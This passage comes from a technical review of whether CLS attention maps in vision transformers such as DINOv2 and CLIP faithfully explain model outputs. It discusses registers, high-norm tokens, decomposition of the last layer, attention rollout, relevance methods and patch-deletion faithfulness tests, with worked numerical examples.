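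Shi and colleagues propose a different explanation, which they call lazy aggregation. They argue that the training objective rewards a correct summary of the whole image, most patches are background, and attention lets information travel anywhere, so the easiest solution is to spread the object's meaning into the background tokens. When they restricted attention to small windows in every layer, the patch most similar to the CLS token fell inside the object's box in 59.8% of images instead of 50.1%, but accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%. These results support a role for long-range attention, though the patch scores measure similarity to the CLS token, not how much it attends to the background.

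Patch features can still improve after the high norms are gone. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, started from a DINOv2 model whose attention bias already suppressed these norms. Giving the CLS and patch tokens separate normalisation layers raised the model's average segmentation score from 64.5 to 65.6.

### Spots without long vectors

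Darcet and colleagues treated bright spots in attention maps and high-norm tokens as the same thing. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiments on more models and found that the two don't always coincide. In DINOv2's ViT-L, some patches dominate the attention map but have ordinary norms at the output. This is possible because the network normalises every token before attention, so a high norm doesn't attract attention by itself.

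Part of the mismatch may arise because Baxevanakis and colleagues measured norms after the last layer, while that layer's attention uses the tokens from the layer before it. Jiang and colleagues found that the largest norms in DINOv2 ViT-L drop in the last layer, which makes high-norm tokens hard to distinguish there. Some of the bright patches may therefore have had high norms when the CLS token attended to them.

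Model size also predicts high-norm tokens less reliably than it first seemed to. Baxevanakis and colleagues found these tokens in small DeiT-III and OpenCLIP models, and their norms were larger in OpenCLIP's Base model than in its much bigger Huge model. Bach et al. (2025), in *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, also found them in DeiT-III Small, where registers only partly removed them. DINOv2's Small and Base models have none at the output.

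The link between long vectors and global information held in several ordinary vision transformers. In Baxevanakis and colleagues' tests, a classifier using a single high-norm token from OpenCLIP Base labelled 69.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 59.2% using an ordinary patch token. But in PVT-b2, which shrinks its grid of patches from stage to stage, ordinary tokens gave higher accuracy than high-norm ones (69.3% against 63.5%). The high-norm tokens in PVT-b2 instead encoded their own positions perfectly, so a long vector doesn't always mean that a token has lost its local information.

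### What do registers and high-norm tokens encode?

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) tries to describe what both kinds of token contain in DINOv2 Small. Varma, Rufail and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on tokens from layer 8 to express each token as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A vision-language model then described the image patches where each feature was most active. Its descriptions were mostly of high-level concepts for features learned from registers, and of texture and background for features learned from high-norm patch tokens.

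These descriptions are weak evidence about what the high-norm tokens contain. Such tokens usually occur at background patches, so a caption of the patch will mention background even if the token holds a summary of the whole scene. The choice of model is also a problem, because DINOv2 Small has no separate group of high-norm tokens at its output. The researchers took the 2.37% of layer-8 patch tokens with the largest norms, a rule that selects tokens in any model, whether or not they form a separate group.

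Varma and colleagues also removed the five most active features from each kind of token and measured how much the network's representation changed. Its similarity to the original fell by 48.17% for registers and 0.31% for high-norm patch tokens. But removing the five least active register features reduced similarity by nearly as much, 47.05%. Each token has only six active features, so if both sets come from these six, they share at least four. The experiment therefore can't show that the semantic features are the important ones. They suggest that the damage depends on how badly the registers are disrupted, rather than on the meaning of the removed features.

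In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) replaced all the registers of DINOv2 Small after every layer. Replacing them with zeros reduced a segmentation score from 71.3 to 61.7, but using registers from other photographs left it at 71.2. Classification showed the same pattern. In these tests, the network needed plausible register values, but they didn't have to come from the right image. A large effect from damaging registers is therefore poor evidence that they carry information about the objects in a photograph.

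### A check before reading a map

A few measurements can show whether a map has these problems. They use the raw attention weights, before anyone drops the CLS or register entries:

1. Run the model on a few hundred randomly chosen images and plot the patch norms, both after the last layer and after the layer before it. Look for a separate group of large values. The cutoff has to suit the model: Jiang and colleagues used 150 for DINOv2 and 75 for OpenCLIP.
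2. For each head, add up the CLS token's attention to the registers.
3. Find the 2% of patches with the most attention in each image, and calculate their share of all attention to patches. Repeat this for the 2% with the largest norms. Even attention would give about 2% in both cases.
4. Mark these patches on the photographs to see whether they lie on objects or on empty background.

If $a_j$ is the CLS token's weight on token *j*, the two shares are

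$$R = \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j, \qquad T = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{top 2\%}} a_j}{\sum_{j \in \text{patches}} a_j}$$

Parodi and colleagues measured *R* in the last layer of four models, each with four registers. In the Small and Base versions of DINOv2, registers received 17.9% and 25.6% of the CLS token's attention. In DINOv3, the next generation, they received 29.1% and 30.6%. If attention were spread evenly, they would receive about 2% or less. An ordinary attention map leaves this share out. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes registers as reallocating the effect rather than eliminating it. The share grows in larger DINOv2 models. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) found that in these larger models, a cleaned map need not reflect the CLS output.

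Suppose a head gives 10% of its attention to the CLS token, 30% to registers and 60% to 256 patches, with 36% going to five patches of sky. Then *R* is 30% and *T* is 36/60, or 60%. The five patches alone reach the usual 60% threshold, so the mask contains only sky and misses the object.

A large *T* can be legitimate, for example when five patches on a cat's face hold most of the weight. An artefact is more likely when the patches lie on plain background and stand out in most heads, as Darcet and colleagues saw in DINOv2. If these patches also have the largest norms, the model probably has the high-norm tokens described above. If their norms are ordinary in both layers, they are attention artefacts that a norm plot would miss. In either case, a second map that leaves out these patches and uses a new colour scale may reveal a faint outline of the object. The original map should appear beside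 it, since the second one hides places where the CLS token does attend.

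## Does the map show what the CLS output is made from?

Readers of a CLS attention map often assume that the CLS output is made from the bright patches. Lappe and Giese (2025) call this the patch integration assumption in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*. They found that it holds in the smaller DINOv2 models but not in the larger ones. Their test relies on the CLS output being a sum and the map showing only some of the numbers that go into it.

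### The last attention step as a sum

In the last layer, the attention step adds new information to the vector that the CLS token already had. For a single head, the result is

$$o = \underbrace{s}_{\text{skip}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{patches}} a_j W v_j}_{\text{patch part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j W v_j}_{\text{register part}} + \underbrace{a_{\text{CLS}} W v_{\text{CLS}}}_{\text{CLS part}}$$

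*s* is the CLS token's vector from the previous layer, which arrives through the skip connection. $a_j$ is the CLS token's attention weight on token *j*, $v_j$ is that token's value, and *W* is this head's share of the output projection. With several heads, each of the last three terms is a sum over heads. The layer's feed-forward network then adds another term, and a normalisation step rescales the result.

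An attention map shows only the patch weights $a_j$. It leaves out the patches' values and the projection, as well as the other three terms. In the toy picture from the first section, the zebra's body had a weight of 0.59 and the tree 0.08. If the body's projected value had length 1 and the tree's had length 10, the tree would contribute a vector of length 0.80 and the body one of length 0.59. Direction matters too, because two bright patches with opposite values can cancel out. In OpenCLIP, the value projection filters out the high-norm tokens, so a very bright spot on the sky may add almost nothing to the output.

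Registers can widen the gap between the map and the output. Suppose that the patches receive 60% of the attention and the registers 40%. The projected values average (0.5, 0) for the patches and (0, 5) for the registers, weighted by attention. The patch part is then 0.6 × (0.5, 0) = (0.3, 0) and the register part is 0.4 × (0, 5) = (0, 2). Leaving aside the other two terms, the total is (0.3, 2), and the cosine between the patch part and the total is

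$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 2^2}} \approx 0.15$$

The register part has a cosine of 0.99 with the total, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The output therefore points almost exactly in the direction of the register part, even though the patches received most of the attention and their weights could trace the object perfectly.

### Adding the values back in CLIP

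*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) computes the quantities that an attention map omits. For each location, it sums the vectors $a_j W v_j$ over heads and layers and projects the result into CLIP's shared image-text space. The dot product of this projection with the vector for a phrase such as "An image of a zebra" shows how strongly that location pushes the output towards the phrase.

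On ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn masks, these contribution maps had an overlap score of 54.5, compared with 43.8 for raw attention. Some of the gain probably comes from the phrase, which specifies the target.

*TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the values from that of the attention weights in the last layer. For each object in COCO, the researchers found the patch whose vector best matched the object's name and checked whether that patch lay inside the object's hand-drawn box. The table shows the percentage of objects for which it did.

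| Vector for each patch | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Final patch token | 19.9 | 14.0 |
| Last-layer value | 21.8 | 26.4 |
| Last-layer value times attention weight | 65.7 | 68.9 |

The values alone locate objects poorly, but multiplying them by the attention weights makes them much better at it. This is evidence in favour of attention maps, since it shows that the weights select useful patches. But the paper doesn't test the weights without the values, so it doesn't show how well an ordinary attention map would do on the same task.

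### One layer out of several

The last layer's map also omits whatever the CLS token collected earlier. Each layer adds to the CLS vector, so the final vector is its starting value plus everything that the layers added, an identity that *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) also uses:

$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\text{attention}^{l} + \text{feed-forward}^{l}\right)$$

The starting vector $x^0$ is the same for every image. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced groups of these terms with their averages over ImageNet, which removes any information specific to the image. Replacing all the feed-forward terms reduced the accuracy of OpenCLIP ViT-L from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing the terms from all but the last four attention layers also made little difference, as did replacing what the CLS token contributed by attending to itself.

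In these models, the output comes mostly from patch tokens in four layers, and the last layer's map covers only one of those layers. This counts only direct effects, and an early layer can also matter a great deal by changing what later layers receive.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, ran a similar test on other networks, replacing layers one after another, starting from the last. The accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 quickly fell to zero. The accuracy of the original DINO and the label-trained DeiT declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers had been replaced. In DINO, whose last-layer maps are the best known, much of the information that identifies the class is therefore also available from earlier layers.

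### Lappe and Giese's test

Lappe and Giese studied the four DINOv2 models with registers: Small (21 million parameters), Base (86 million), Large (300 million) and Giant (1.1 billion). On COCO photographs, the CLS token in the last layer of Small and Base attended mainly to patches. In Large and Giant, it attended more to registers. The share of attention on patches in Giant varied widely between images, from almost none to most of it.

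A large share of attention needn't mean a large contribution to the output, so the researchers also intervened in the last layer. They set the CLS token's attention weights on the registers to zero to get an output based on patches, then set its weights on the patches to zero to get one based on registers. This comparison leaves out the skip connection, which they tested separately.

They compared each partial output with the full one using linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let *X* and *Y* be two sets of outputs for the same *n* images, with one row per image and the average row subtracted. Then

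$$\operatorname{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\operatorname{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of images, so it shows which images the network represents as similar. CKA is 1 if *X* and *Y* give the same pattern of similarities, apart from overall scale, and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common.

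In the Small and Base models, the patch-based output matched the full output almost perfectly. The match worsened as the models grew, and in Giant the register-based output was closer to the full output than the patch-based one was. Results on ImageNet were the same.

In the second test, one-shot classification, Lappe and Giese trained a classifier on the full output for one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested it on partial outputs for a second photograph from each class. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the classifier's top five. With the patch-based output, the classifier did poorly for the Large and Giant models.

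They also show a single photograph for which Giant's attention map has none of the bright spots that appear in the version without registers. The cosine between the patch part and the attention layer's full output is −0.0092, so the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. If the patch and register parts were perpendicular to each other, as in the example above, the cosine would be positive. A value just below zero means that the register part points partly against the patch part and cancels it. For instance, if the patch part is (0.3, 0) and the register part is (−0.3, 2), the total is (0, 2) and the cosine is exactly 0.

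Lappe and Giese note that not every image shows such a large disconnect, and they don't report an average cosine. The CKA results are therefore better evidence that the assumption fails in general. But they cover only one family of models, trained with one method, and the Base model, which many researchers use, passes the CKA test.

### Do the registers supply information about the image?

Lappe and Giese conclude that large models form their summaries primarily from information in the registers. Showing this takes more than showing that the register part is large. Suppose the register part is (0, 2) for every image, while the patch part is (0.3, 0) for cats and (−0.3, 0) for dogs. The patch part then has a cosine of only 0.15 with the total, but it is the only part that distinguishes cats from dogs.

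CKA correctly gives 1 in this case because it subtracts the average. However, the directions in which the outputs vary most can dominate the score. If the register part is (0, 0.4) for half of the cats and half of the dogs and (0, 3.6) for the rest, CKA between the patch part and the total falls to 0.04, even though the patches still provide everything that separates cats from dogs. Attention to registers varies a lot between images in Giant, so an effect like this could account for some of the poor match.

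The one-shot test has a different weakness. The classifier learned from full outputs, so an output without its register part may be unlike anything in its training. Training another classifier on the patch part would show whether that part lacks the class information or contains it in a form that the first classifier can't use.

An earlier experiment suggests that the registers' image-specific content matters little for classification. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced every register in every layer of DINOv2 with its average over 10,000 photographs. ImageNet accuracy fell from 86.3% to 86.2% in the Large model and stayed at 87.0% in the Giant model. They conclude that registers act as learned biases, which are fixed vectors that the network adds regardless of the image.

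The two studies can both be right, for several reasons. Even if a register's content is fixed, its contribution still grows and shrinks with the attention it receives. The network could also classify the image using the patch tokens or the skip connection, which Lappe and Giese excluded from their register test. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) notes that DINOv2's classification head receives the average of all patch tokens along with the CLS vector, so accuracy with that head could stay high even if the CLS vector got worse.

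Registers differ between images, even though Lappe and Giese found an average cosine of 0.9989 across photographs for the longest register in Giant's second-to-last layer. A few very large entries dominate that figure, and the normalisation before attention shrinks them, so the remaining entries can still pass on information about the image. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026), giving a probe the registers as well as the average patch token raised the share of variation it explained from 0.211 to 0.228 for a thumbnail of the image and from 0.735 to 0.820 for a measure of the image's overall average.

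There is good evidence that the register part is large, but its role is less clear. If it mostly acts as a bias, the patch map could be a better guide to what distinguishes one image from another than a cosine near zero suggests.

Tests on DINOv3 haven't settled the question. Parodi and colleagues repeated their register replacements on it, using averages, matched random noise, and registers from other photographs, and classification and segmentation scores changed by at most 0.4 points. But they tested only Small and Base, the sizes at which DINOv2 passes Lappe and Giese's test, and they didn't divide the last layer's output into patch and register parts.

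### The skip connection in the largest model

Lappe and Giese then looked at DINOv2 without registers, where the CLS token itself can store global information from layer to layer. They compared the lengths of the patch part and the skip vector *s*. Both were substantial in the Small, Base and Large models, but in Giant the skip vector was far longer.

The way the CLS token changes through the layers fits this. In the three smaller models, it changes sharply in the last layer. In Giant, it approaches its final direction gradually and is already very similar to the final output by the second-to-last layer, so the last layer apparently makes only small corrections. The CKA results were similar, since the patch part alone matched the output poorly in the larger models.

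Vector length is a rough measure of influence, because a few huge entries could make the skip vector long without carrying much information. The CKA test is less vulnerable to this if those entries are nearly the same in every image. A comparable effect occurs in CLIP's patch tokens. When Liu and colleagues averaged the attention output inside an object's box, they named the object correctly in 35.7% of cases with ViT-B/16. Accuracy fell to 15.1% after the skip connection added the patch's earlier vector.

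Giant's CLS output can still depend on the patches when the skip connection dominates, because the skip vector contains whatever earlier layers added to the CLS token, and much of that may have come from patches. Giant's last-layer map is misleading because the important attention may have happened several layers earlier. Maps from those layers might show it, but Lappe and Giese examined only the last layer's attention.

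### A patch token is not a patch of the image

Even where the patch part makes up the whole output, earlier layers have already mixed background information into the object's tokens, as the bird experiment in the first section suggested. Balasubramanian and colleagues similarly warn that each "token" in their decomposition is an input to a layer, not a piece of the image.

Suppose that, before the last layer, each object token contains 60% object information and 40% background information, while each background token contains 20% and 80%. A map with 90% of its weight on the object then gives an output with

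$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.56$$

or 56% object information. Real layers don't simply average their inputs, so these shares are only an illustration. They do show how a map could look almost perfect while nearly half of the output came from the background.

A masking test by Shi and colleagues supports their idea that object information also spreads the other way, into background tokens. In a label-trained ViT-B/16, they found the patches whose final tokens were most similar to the CLS token, which were mostly background. They then masked those patches in the input images and ran the network again. Accuracy didn't fall with up to 70% of the patches masked, and it rose by as much as 1.2 points, so the network didn't need those pixels to classify the images.

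The amount of mixing may vary between networks. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) reports that in most layers of DINOv2, image tokens attend only to others nearby. In its experiments, replacing attention with a network that processes each token separately caused little loss in performance. This suggests that DINOv2 can work with little long-range mixing, although a replacement that performs well doesn't prove that the original network works the same way. Short-range attention can also carry information a long way over many layers. If each patch attended only to its immediate neighbours, information could travel eleven patches in every direction before the last layer of a 12-layer network, which is far enough to reach every patch from the middle of a 14 × 14 grid.

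Information also flows from the CLS token back to the patches. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026) found that attention in DINOv2 Large makes the CLS and patch tokens much more similar, and that the normalisation before the next attention step separates them again. Parodi and colleagues replaced the CLS token with zeros after every layer of DINOv2 Small. Segmentation scores, which used only the patch tokens, fell from 70.8 to 33.7 in the version without registers, but only from 71.3 to 70.7 in the version with them. As with zeroing the registers, zeroing the CLS token may exaggerate how much the patches rely on it.

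### Would removing the registers and the early CLS token help?

Lappe and Giese argue that models should have no registers and no CLS token in the hidden layers. A summary token would appear only at the end, so its skip vector would be the same for every image. All image-specific information in the output would then have to come from the final patch tokens, and the patch integration assumption would hold by design.

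SimPool summarises the image only after the last layer, so it already comes close to this. Its results suggest the design can work, but they came from small models, and Lappe and Giese found the failures in large ones.

Without registers, a large network might go back to storing global information in background patches. Lappe and Giese recognise this and recommend training patch tokens directly to stay local, for example by encouraging each one to resemble its neighbours. They didn't train such a model, and they say that finding out whether it would perform worse on whole-image tasks requires comparing models of matched complexity.

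Marouani and colleagues propose a less drastic change that keeps the CLS token. They give it separate normalisation layers and its own weights in some of the early query, key and value projections. Together, these changes raised a Large model's average segmentation score by up to 2.2 points, with about 8% more parameters and little effect on classification. They tested the quality of the features but did not test whether the final patch tokens account for the CLS output, and their design keeps the skip connection that dominates in the Giant model.

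Researchers can compute the terms of the sum for existing models without retraining them, and publish the terms' sizes beside the map. Lappe and Giese's design would make the map account more completely for the final step, but earlier layers would still mix information about the object with information about its background. Researchers have to change the photograph to find out which parts of it affect the output.

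## Does the map explain the model's prediction?

An attention map is a faithful explanation of a prediction if changing the bright patches affects the prediction more than changing the dark ones. Researchers in language processing were arguing about this in 2019, before the first paper on vision transformers, and their experiments raise most of the questions that apply to images. In image tests so far, maps built only from attention weights predict the effect of removing patches better than chance, but worse than methods that also use the score of the class being explained.

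### The dispute in language processing

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied text classifiers in which a recurrent network produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer gives each vector a weight, and the classifier makes its prediction from the weighted sum. Many people took the words with the largest weights to be the reasons for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace compared these weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the change in the output when the word is missing. The two measures agreed well with each other but only weakly with attention. Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights of trained networks. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched, separately for each text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave almost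 the same output. They often found such weights, and concluded that standard attention modules don't provide meaningful explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the comparison with other measures but object to the search for substitute attention weights that give the same prediction. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with its other parameters, but no trained network produced the substitute weights. In one dataset, the film reviews average 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many weightings will give the same result. They add that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

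In the first of four experiments, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks with equal attention weights on every word. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. They excluded these datasets because attention can't explain much about predictions that are nearly as accurate without it.

They also retrained the ordinary network from eight random starting points. On single sentences from film reviews (SST), the attention weights changed little between runs. On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, the attention weights for one of the two classes varied so much that Jain and Wallace's substitute weights seemed less remarkable.

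The third experiment used a simple network that processes each word without its context and combines the words using weights supplied from outside. If the original network's attention picks out informative words, its weights should help the simple network too. The fourth experiment used an adversary, a complete network trained to match the original's outputs while keeping its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. The table gives F1 scores, including the simple network's scores with the adversary's weights.

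| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Original, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, the original's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
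| Simple, an adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network did better with the original network's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. Trained attention therefore contains information about which words matter. But adversaries with very different attention could be as accurate as the original networks, which supports Jain and Wallace's point that the same predictions can come with different weights. On three of the four datasets, the simple network did much worse with the adversary's weights than with the original network's.

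Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible, meaning convincing to a person. To test faithfulness, Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance and measured how soon the decision changed. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that Serrano and Smith got a better ranking by combining each attention weight with its gradient than by using the weight alone. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) found that inputs with high attention can suppress a prediction, so a large weight may mark evidence against the answer.

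### What carries over to a model without classes

A vision transformer has many attention layers, while Jain and Wallace's networks had one. Replacing the CLS token's attention weights in the last layer therefore tests only that layer. The output might hardly change because the CLS token already contained the relevant information from earlier layers, as seems to happen in DINOv2's Giant model.

A self-supervised model such as DINO also has no class prediction to explain. It outputs a vector, and the CLS map is the same regardless of how that vector is later used. Suppose the map is bright only on a dog, and one classifier uses the CLS vector to identify the dog's breed while another uses it to tell lawns from beaches. The map might be a good guide to the first classifier's answer, but it would be a poor guide to the second's if replacing the grass with sand changes that answer.

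Some of the text experiments carry over easily. A researcher could give all patches equal weight in the last layer and measure how much the CLS vector changes, or train DINO from several random starting points and compare the maps. A comparison with gradients needs a single number to differentiate. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, use the similarity between the CLS vectors of an image and its mirror image:

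$$s = \cos\big(g(x),\, g(x')\big)$$

Here *g* is the network, *x* the image and *x′* the mirrored version. Any method that traces a class score back to the pixels can trace *s* instead. Nishankar and colleagues tried this on 30 images with six differently pretrained ViT-B networks, and report that the training objective determines which parts of an image count as evidence. Such a map explains why the two vectors are similar, but not why a later classifier calls the animal a dog.

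### Rollout through two layers

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, includes the earlier layers. It averages the heads in each layer and assumes that half of each token's new vector comes from attention and half from the skip connection. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, write the rule as

$$R_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)\,R_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

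where $A_l$ is the averaged attention matrix of layer *l* and *I* is the identity matrix, which represents the skip connection. The CLS row of the final $R_l$ becomes the map.

Suppose an image has just two patches, a zebra and some grass, and the network has two layers. In the first layer, the tokens have these attention weights:

| Token | On CLS | On zebra | On grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
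| Zebra | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Grass | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Adding the identity matrix and halving gives the contents of each token after layer 1, according to rollout:

| Token | From CLS | From zebra | From grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Zebra | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Grass | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In layer 2, the CLS token gives 0.9 of its attention to the zebra token and 0.1 to the grass token. Mixing in the skip connection turns these weights into 0.5 for CLS, 0.45 for the zebra and 0.05 for the grass. The two patches' shares of the final CLS token are then

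$$\text{zebra: } 0.5(0.2) + 0.45(0.6) + 0.05(0.1) = 0.375$$

$$\text{grass: } 0.5(0.2) + 0.45(0.4) + 0.05(0.9) = 0.325$$

The remaining 0.3 comes from the original CLS vector. Excluding that share, the zebra accounts for 54% of the rest and the grass for 46%. The ordinary last-layer map would give the zebra 90%, because it leaves out the grass information that the zebra token picked up in layer 1.

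Rollout corrects for mixing between layers but doesn't use the values, so it counts a token whose value vector is close to zero as fully as any other. It also assumes that the skip connection and the attention output contribute equally, which is wrong when the skip vector is much longer, as in DINOv2 Giant. Finally, rollout doesn't use the class score, so if a photograph shows a dog and a horse, it produces the same map for "dog" as for "horse". The ordinary CLS map has this last limitation too.

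Repeated averaging also tends to flatten the map. *Does Explainability Transfer?*, an August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, found that rollout produced by far the most evenly spread maps of any attention or gradient method on ViT-B/16. Rollout's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object in 64% of images, compared with 61% for a random point. Rollout was also the most stable method when the researchers slightly changed the input, but a nearly flat map has little detail that could change.

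### Adding gradients and relevance

Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method makes the map depend on the class. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the score of one class and works backwards, dividing it among the inputs of each layer in turn. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues explain in *Revisiting LRP* (2025) that the total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer. For example, if two inputs contributed 8 and 2 to an output of 10, and that output has a relevance of 5, the inputs receive 4 and 1.

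Chefer and colleagues combine this relevance with attention and gradients:

1. Choose a class and pass its relevance back through the network, so that every attention weight gets a relevance score.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight. A positive gradient means that more attention there would raise the score.
3. Multiply relevance by gradient, set negative results to zero and average over the heads.
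4. Add the identity matrix for the skip connection, multiply the layers' matrices together as in rollout, and take the CLS row.

For one layer with *H* heads, steps 3 and 4 give the matrix

$$\bar A_l = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\!\left(\nabla A_{l,h} \odot R_{l,h},\; 0\right)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Suppose that, in a network with one head, the CLS token's weights on the zebra and the grass have relevance 0.5 and 0.3, and their gradients for the class "zebra" are +1 and −2. The products are 0.5 and −0.6, so the entries for this layer become 0.5 and 0. With another class, the gradients and the map would be different.

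Setting negative products to zero hides evidence against the class. Bakish and colleagues, including Chefer, also point out that earlier relevance methods for transformers assign no relevance to the position embeddings, so part of the total is lost. If a network relies partly on an object being in the centre, these methods would leave out some of the explanation.

### Removing patches in order

A deletion test checks a map by removing patches and running the network again. If the map is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly when the brightest patches go first and slowly when the darkest go first. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, remove all 196 patches one at a time by setting them to zero, and define

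$$\text{Faithfulness} = \text{AUC}_{\text{least first}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{most first}}$$

AUC here is the area under the curve of accuracy as patches disappear, which is roughly the average accuracy over all the steps.

The toy picture from the first section had four patches: a zebra's body, its legs, a tree and the sky. Suppose the network correctly answers "zebra" if either zebra patch is visible, and the map ranks the patches body, legs, tree, sky. If we remove the patches in that order, the answer is still correct after one of the four steps. If we remove them in reverse order, it is still correct after three. The faithfulness score is the difference between these fractions, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A map with the opposite ranking would score −0.5, and random rankings would average zero.

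Su and Luo applied this test to a ViT-B/16 classifier in March 2026. The table also shows how much each method's thresholded map overlaps the object in ImageNet images. AG-CAM combines attention with class gradients. BiCAM, Su and Luo's own method, multiplies attention weights, values and gradients in the last eight of twelve layers and keeps negative contributions.

| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes | ImageNet overlap |
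|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Relevance, after Chefer | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| AG-CAM | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

Rollout is better than a random ranking on all three datasets, so attention weights contain some information about which patches matter. It falls furthest behind on VOC photographs that contain objects of two classes. Removing rollout's brightest patches first left an average accuracy of 0.71 on these images, compared with 0.47 for BiCAM. This is consistent with the fact that rollout doesn't use a class score, so its brightest patches may lie on the other object.

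These results bear only indirectly on DINO's maps. Su and Luo tested a classifier and didn't include the ordinary last-layer CLS map. They also chose BiCAM's settings on VOC, one of the datasets in the table, which may have helped BiCAM a little. But the gap between rollout and every method that uses the class is large and appears on all three datasets.

### Problems with removal tests

Halfway through Su and Luo's test, 98 of the 196 patches are blank. Ordinary training photographs don't look like this, so a network may fail because the image is unfamiliar rather than because it has lost the evidence it normally uses. Filling the gaps with blur or pieces of other photographs may give a different ranking. In their August benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues call for replacements that keep the image realistic. Training the network on masked images first would make them more familiar, but the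 test would then evaluate a different network. MAE is a partial exception because its encoder learns from images with most patches missing.

Removing patches one at a time also gives misleading results when several of them contain the same evidence. In the toy picture, removing either the body or the legs alone has no effect, although the network needs at least one of them. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, list the assumption that different parts of an input contribute independently among the usual foundations of faithfulness. This assumption is false here, so testing each patch separately would suggest that neither zebra patch matters.

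Two versions of the test can also give conflicting results for the same maps. An insertion test adds patches in order of importance, and a faster rise in the class score counts as better. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) ran both tests on photographs of Mexican buildings. AttnLRP, a newer relevance method, did slightly better than rollout at deletion (0.315 against 0.345, where lower is better) but much worse at insertion (0.552 against 0.848, where higher is better). A paper that reported only one test could therefore present either method as more faithful, depending on which test it chose.

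Two studies by Nishankar and colleagues show how much results also depend on the architecture. The August benchmark compares 13 methods on eight networks, using 1,000 photographs. For localisation, the average correlation between the networks' rankings of the methods was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal features by their gradients, put its brightest pixel inside the object's box in 98% of images on a convolutional network but only 55% on EfficientViT-B2, which is worse than choosing a point at random.

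The September study, *HiLRP*, covers 14 earlier methods on ten architectures and finds that none is reliable on all ten. Rollout can't run on eight of them because it needs a CLS token and ordinary attention. However, the study's conclusion is also based largely on whether the brightest pixel falls on the object, which doesn't test faithfulness.

Both studies include Faithfulness Correlation, a common faithfulness metric. It changes random sets of pixels and measures whether the model's output changes more for sets that the map weights more heavily. Average scores lie between −0.072 and 0.085 across all methods and architectures, while scores for single photographs typically vary by about 0.23. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the metric is no better than noise.

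However, the variation between single photographs is much larger than the uncertainty in their average, which would have a standard error of only about 0.007 over 1,000 photographs. The August study provides better evidence with a rank test, which found no consistent difference between the methods across the eight networks (p = 0.57).

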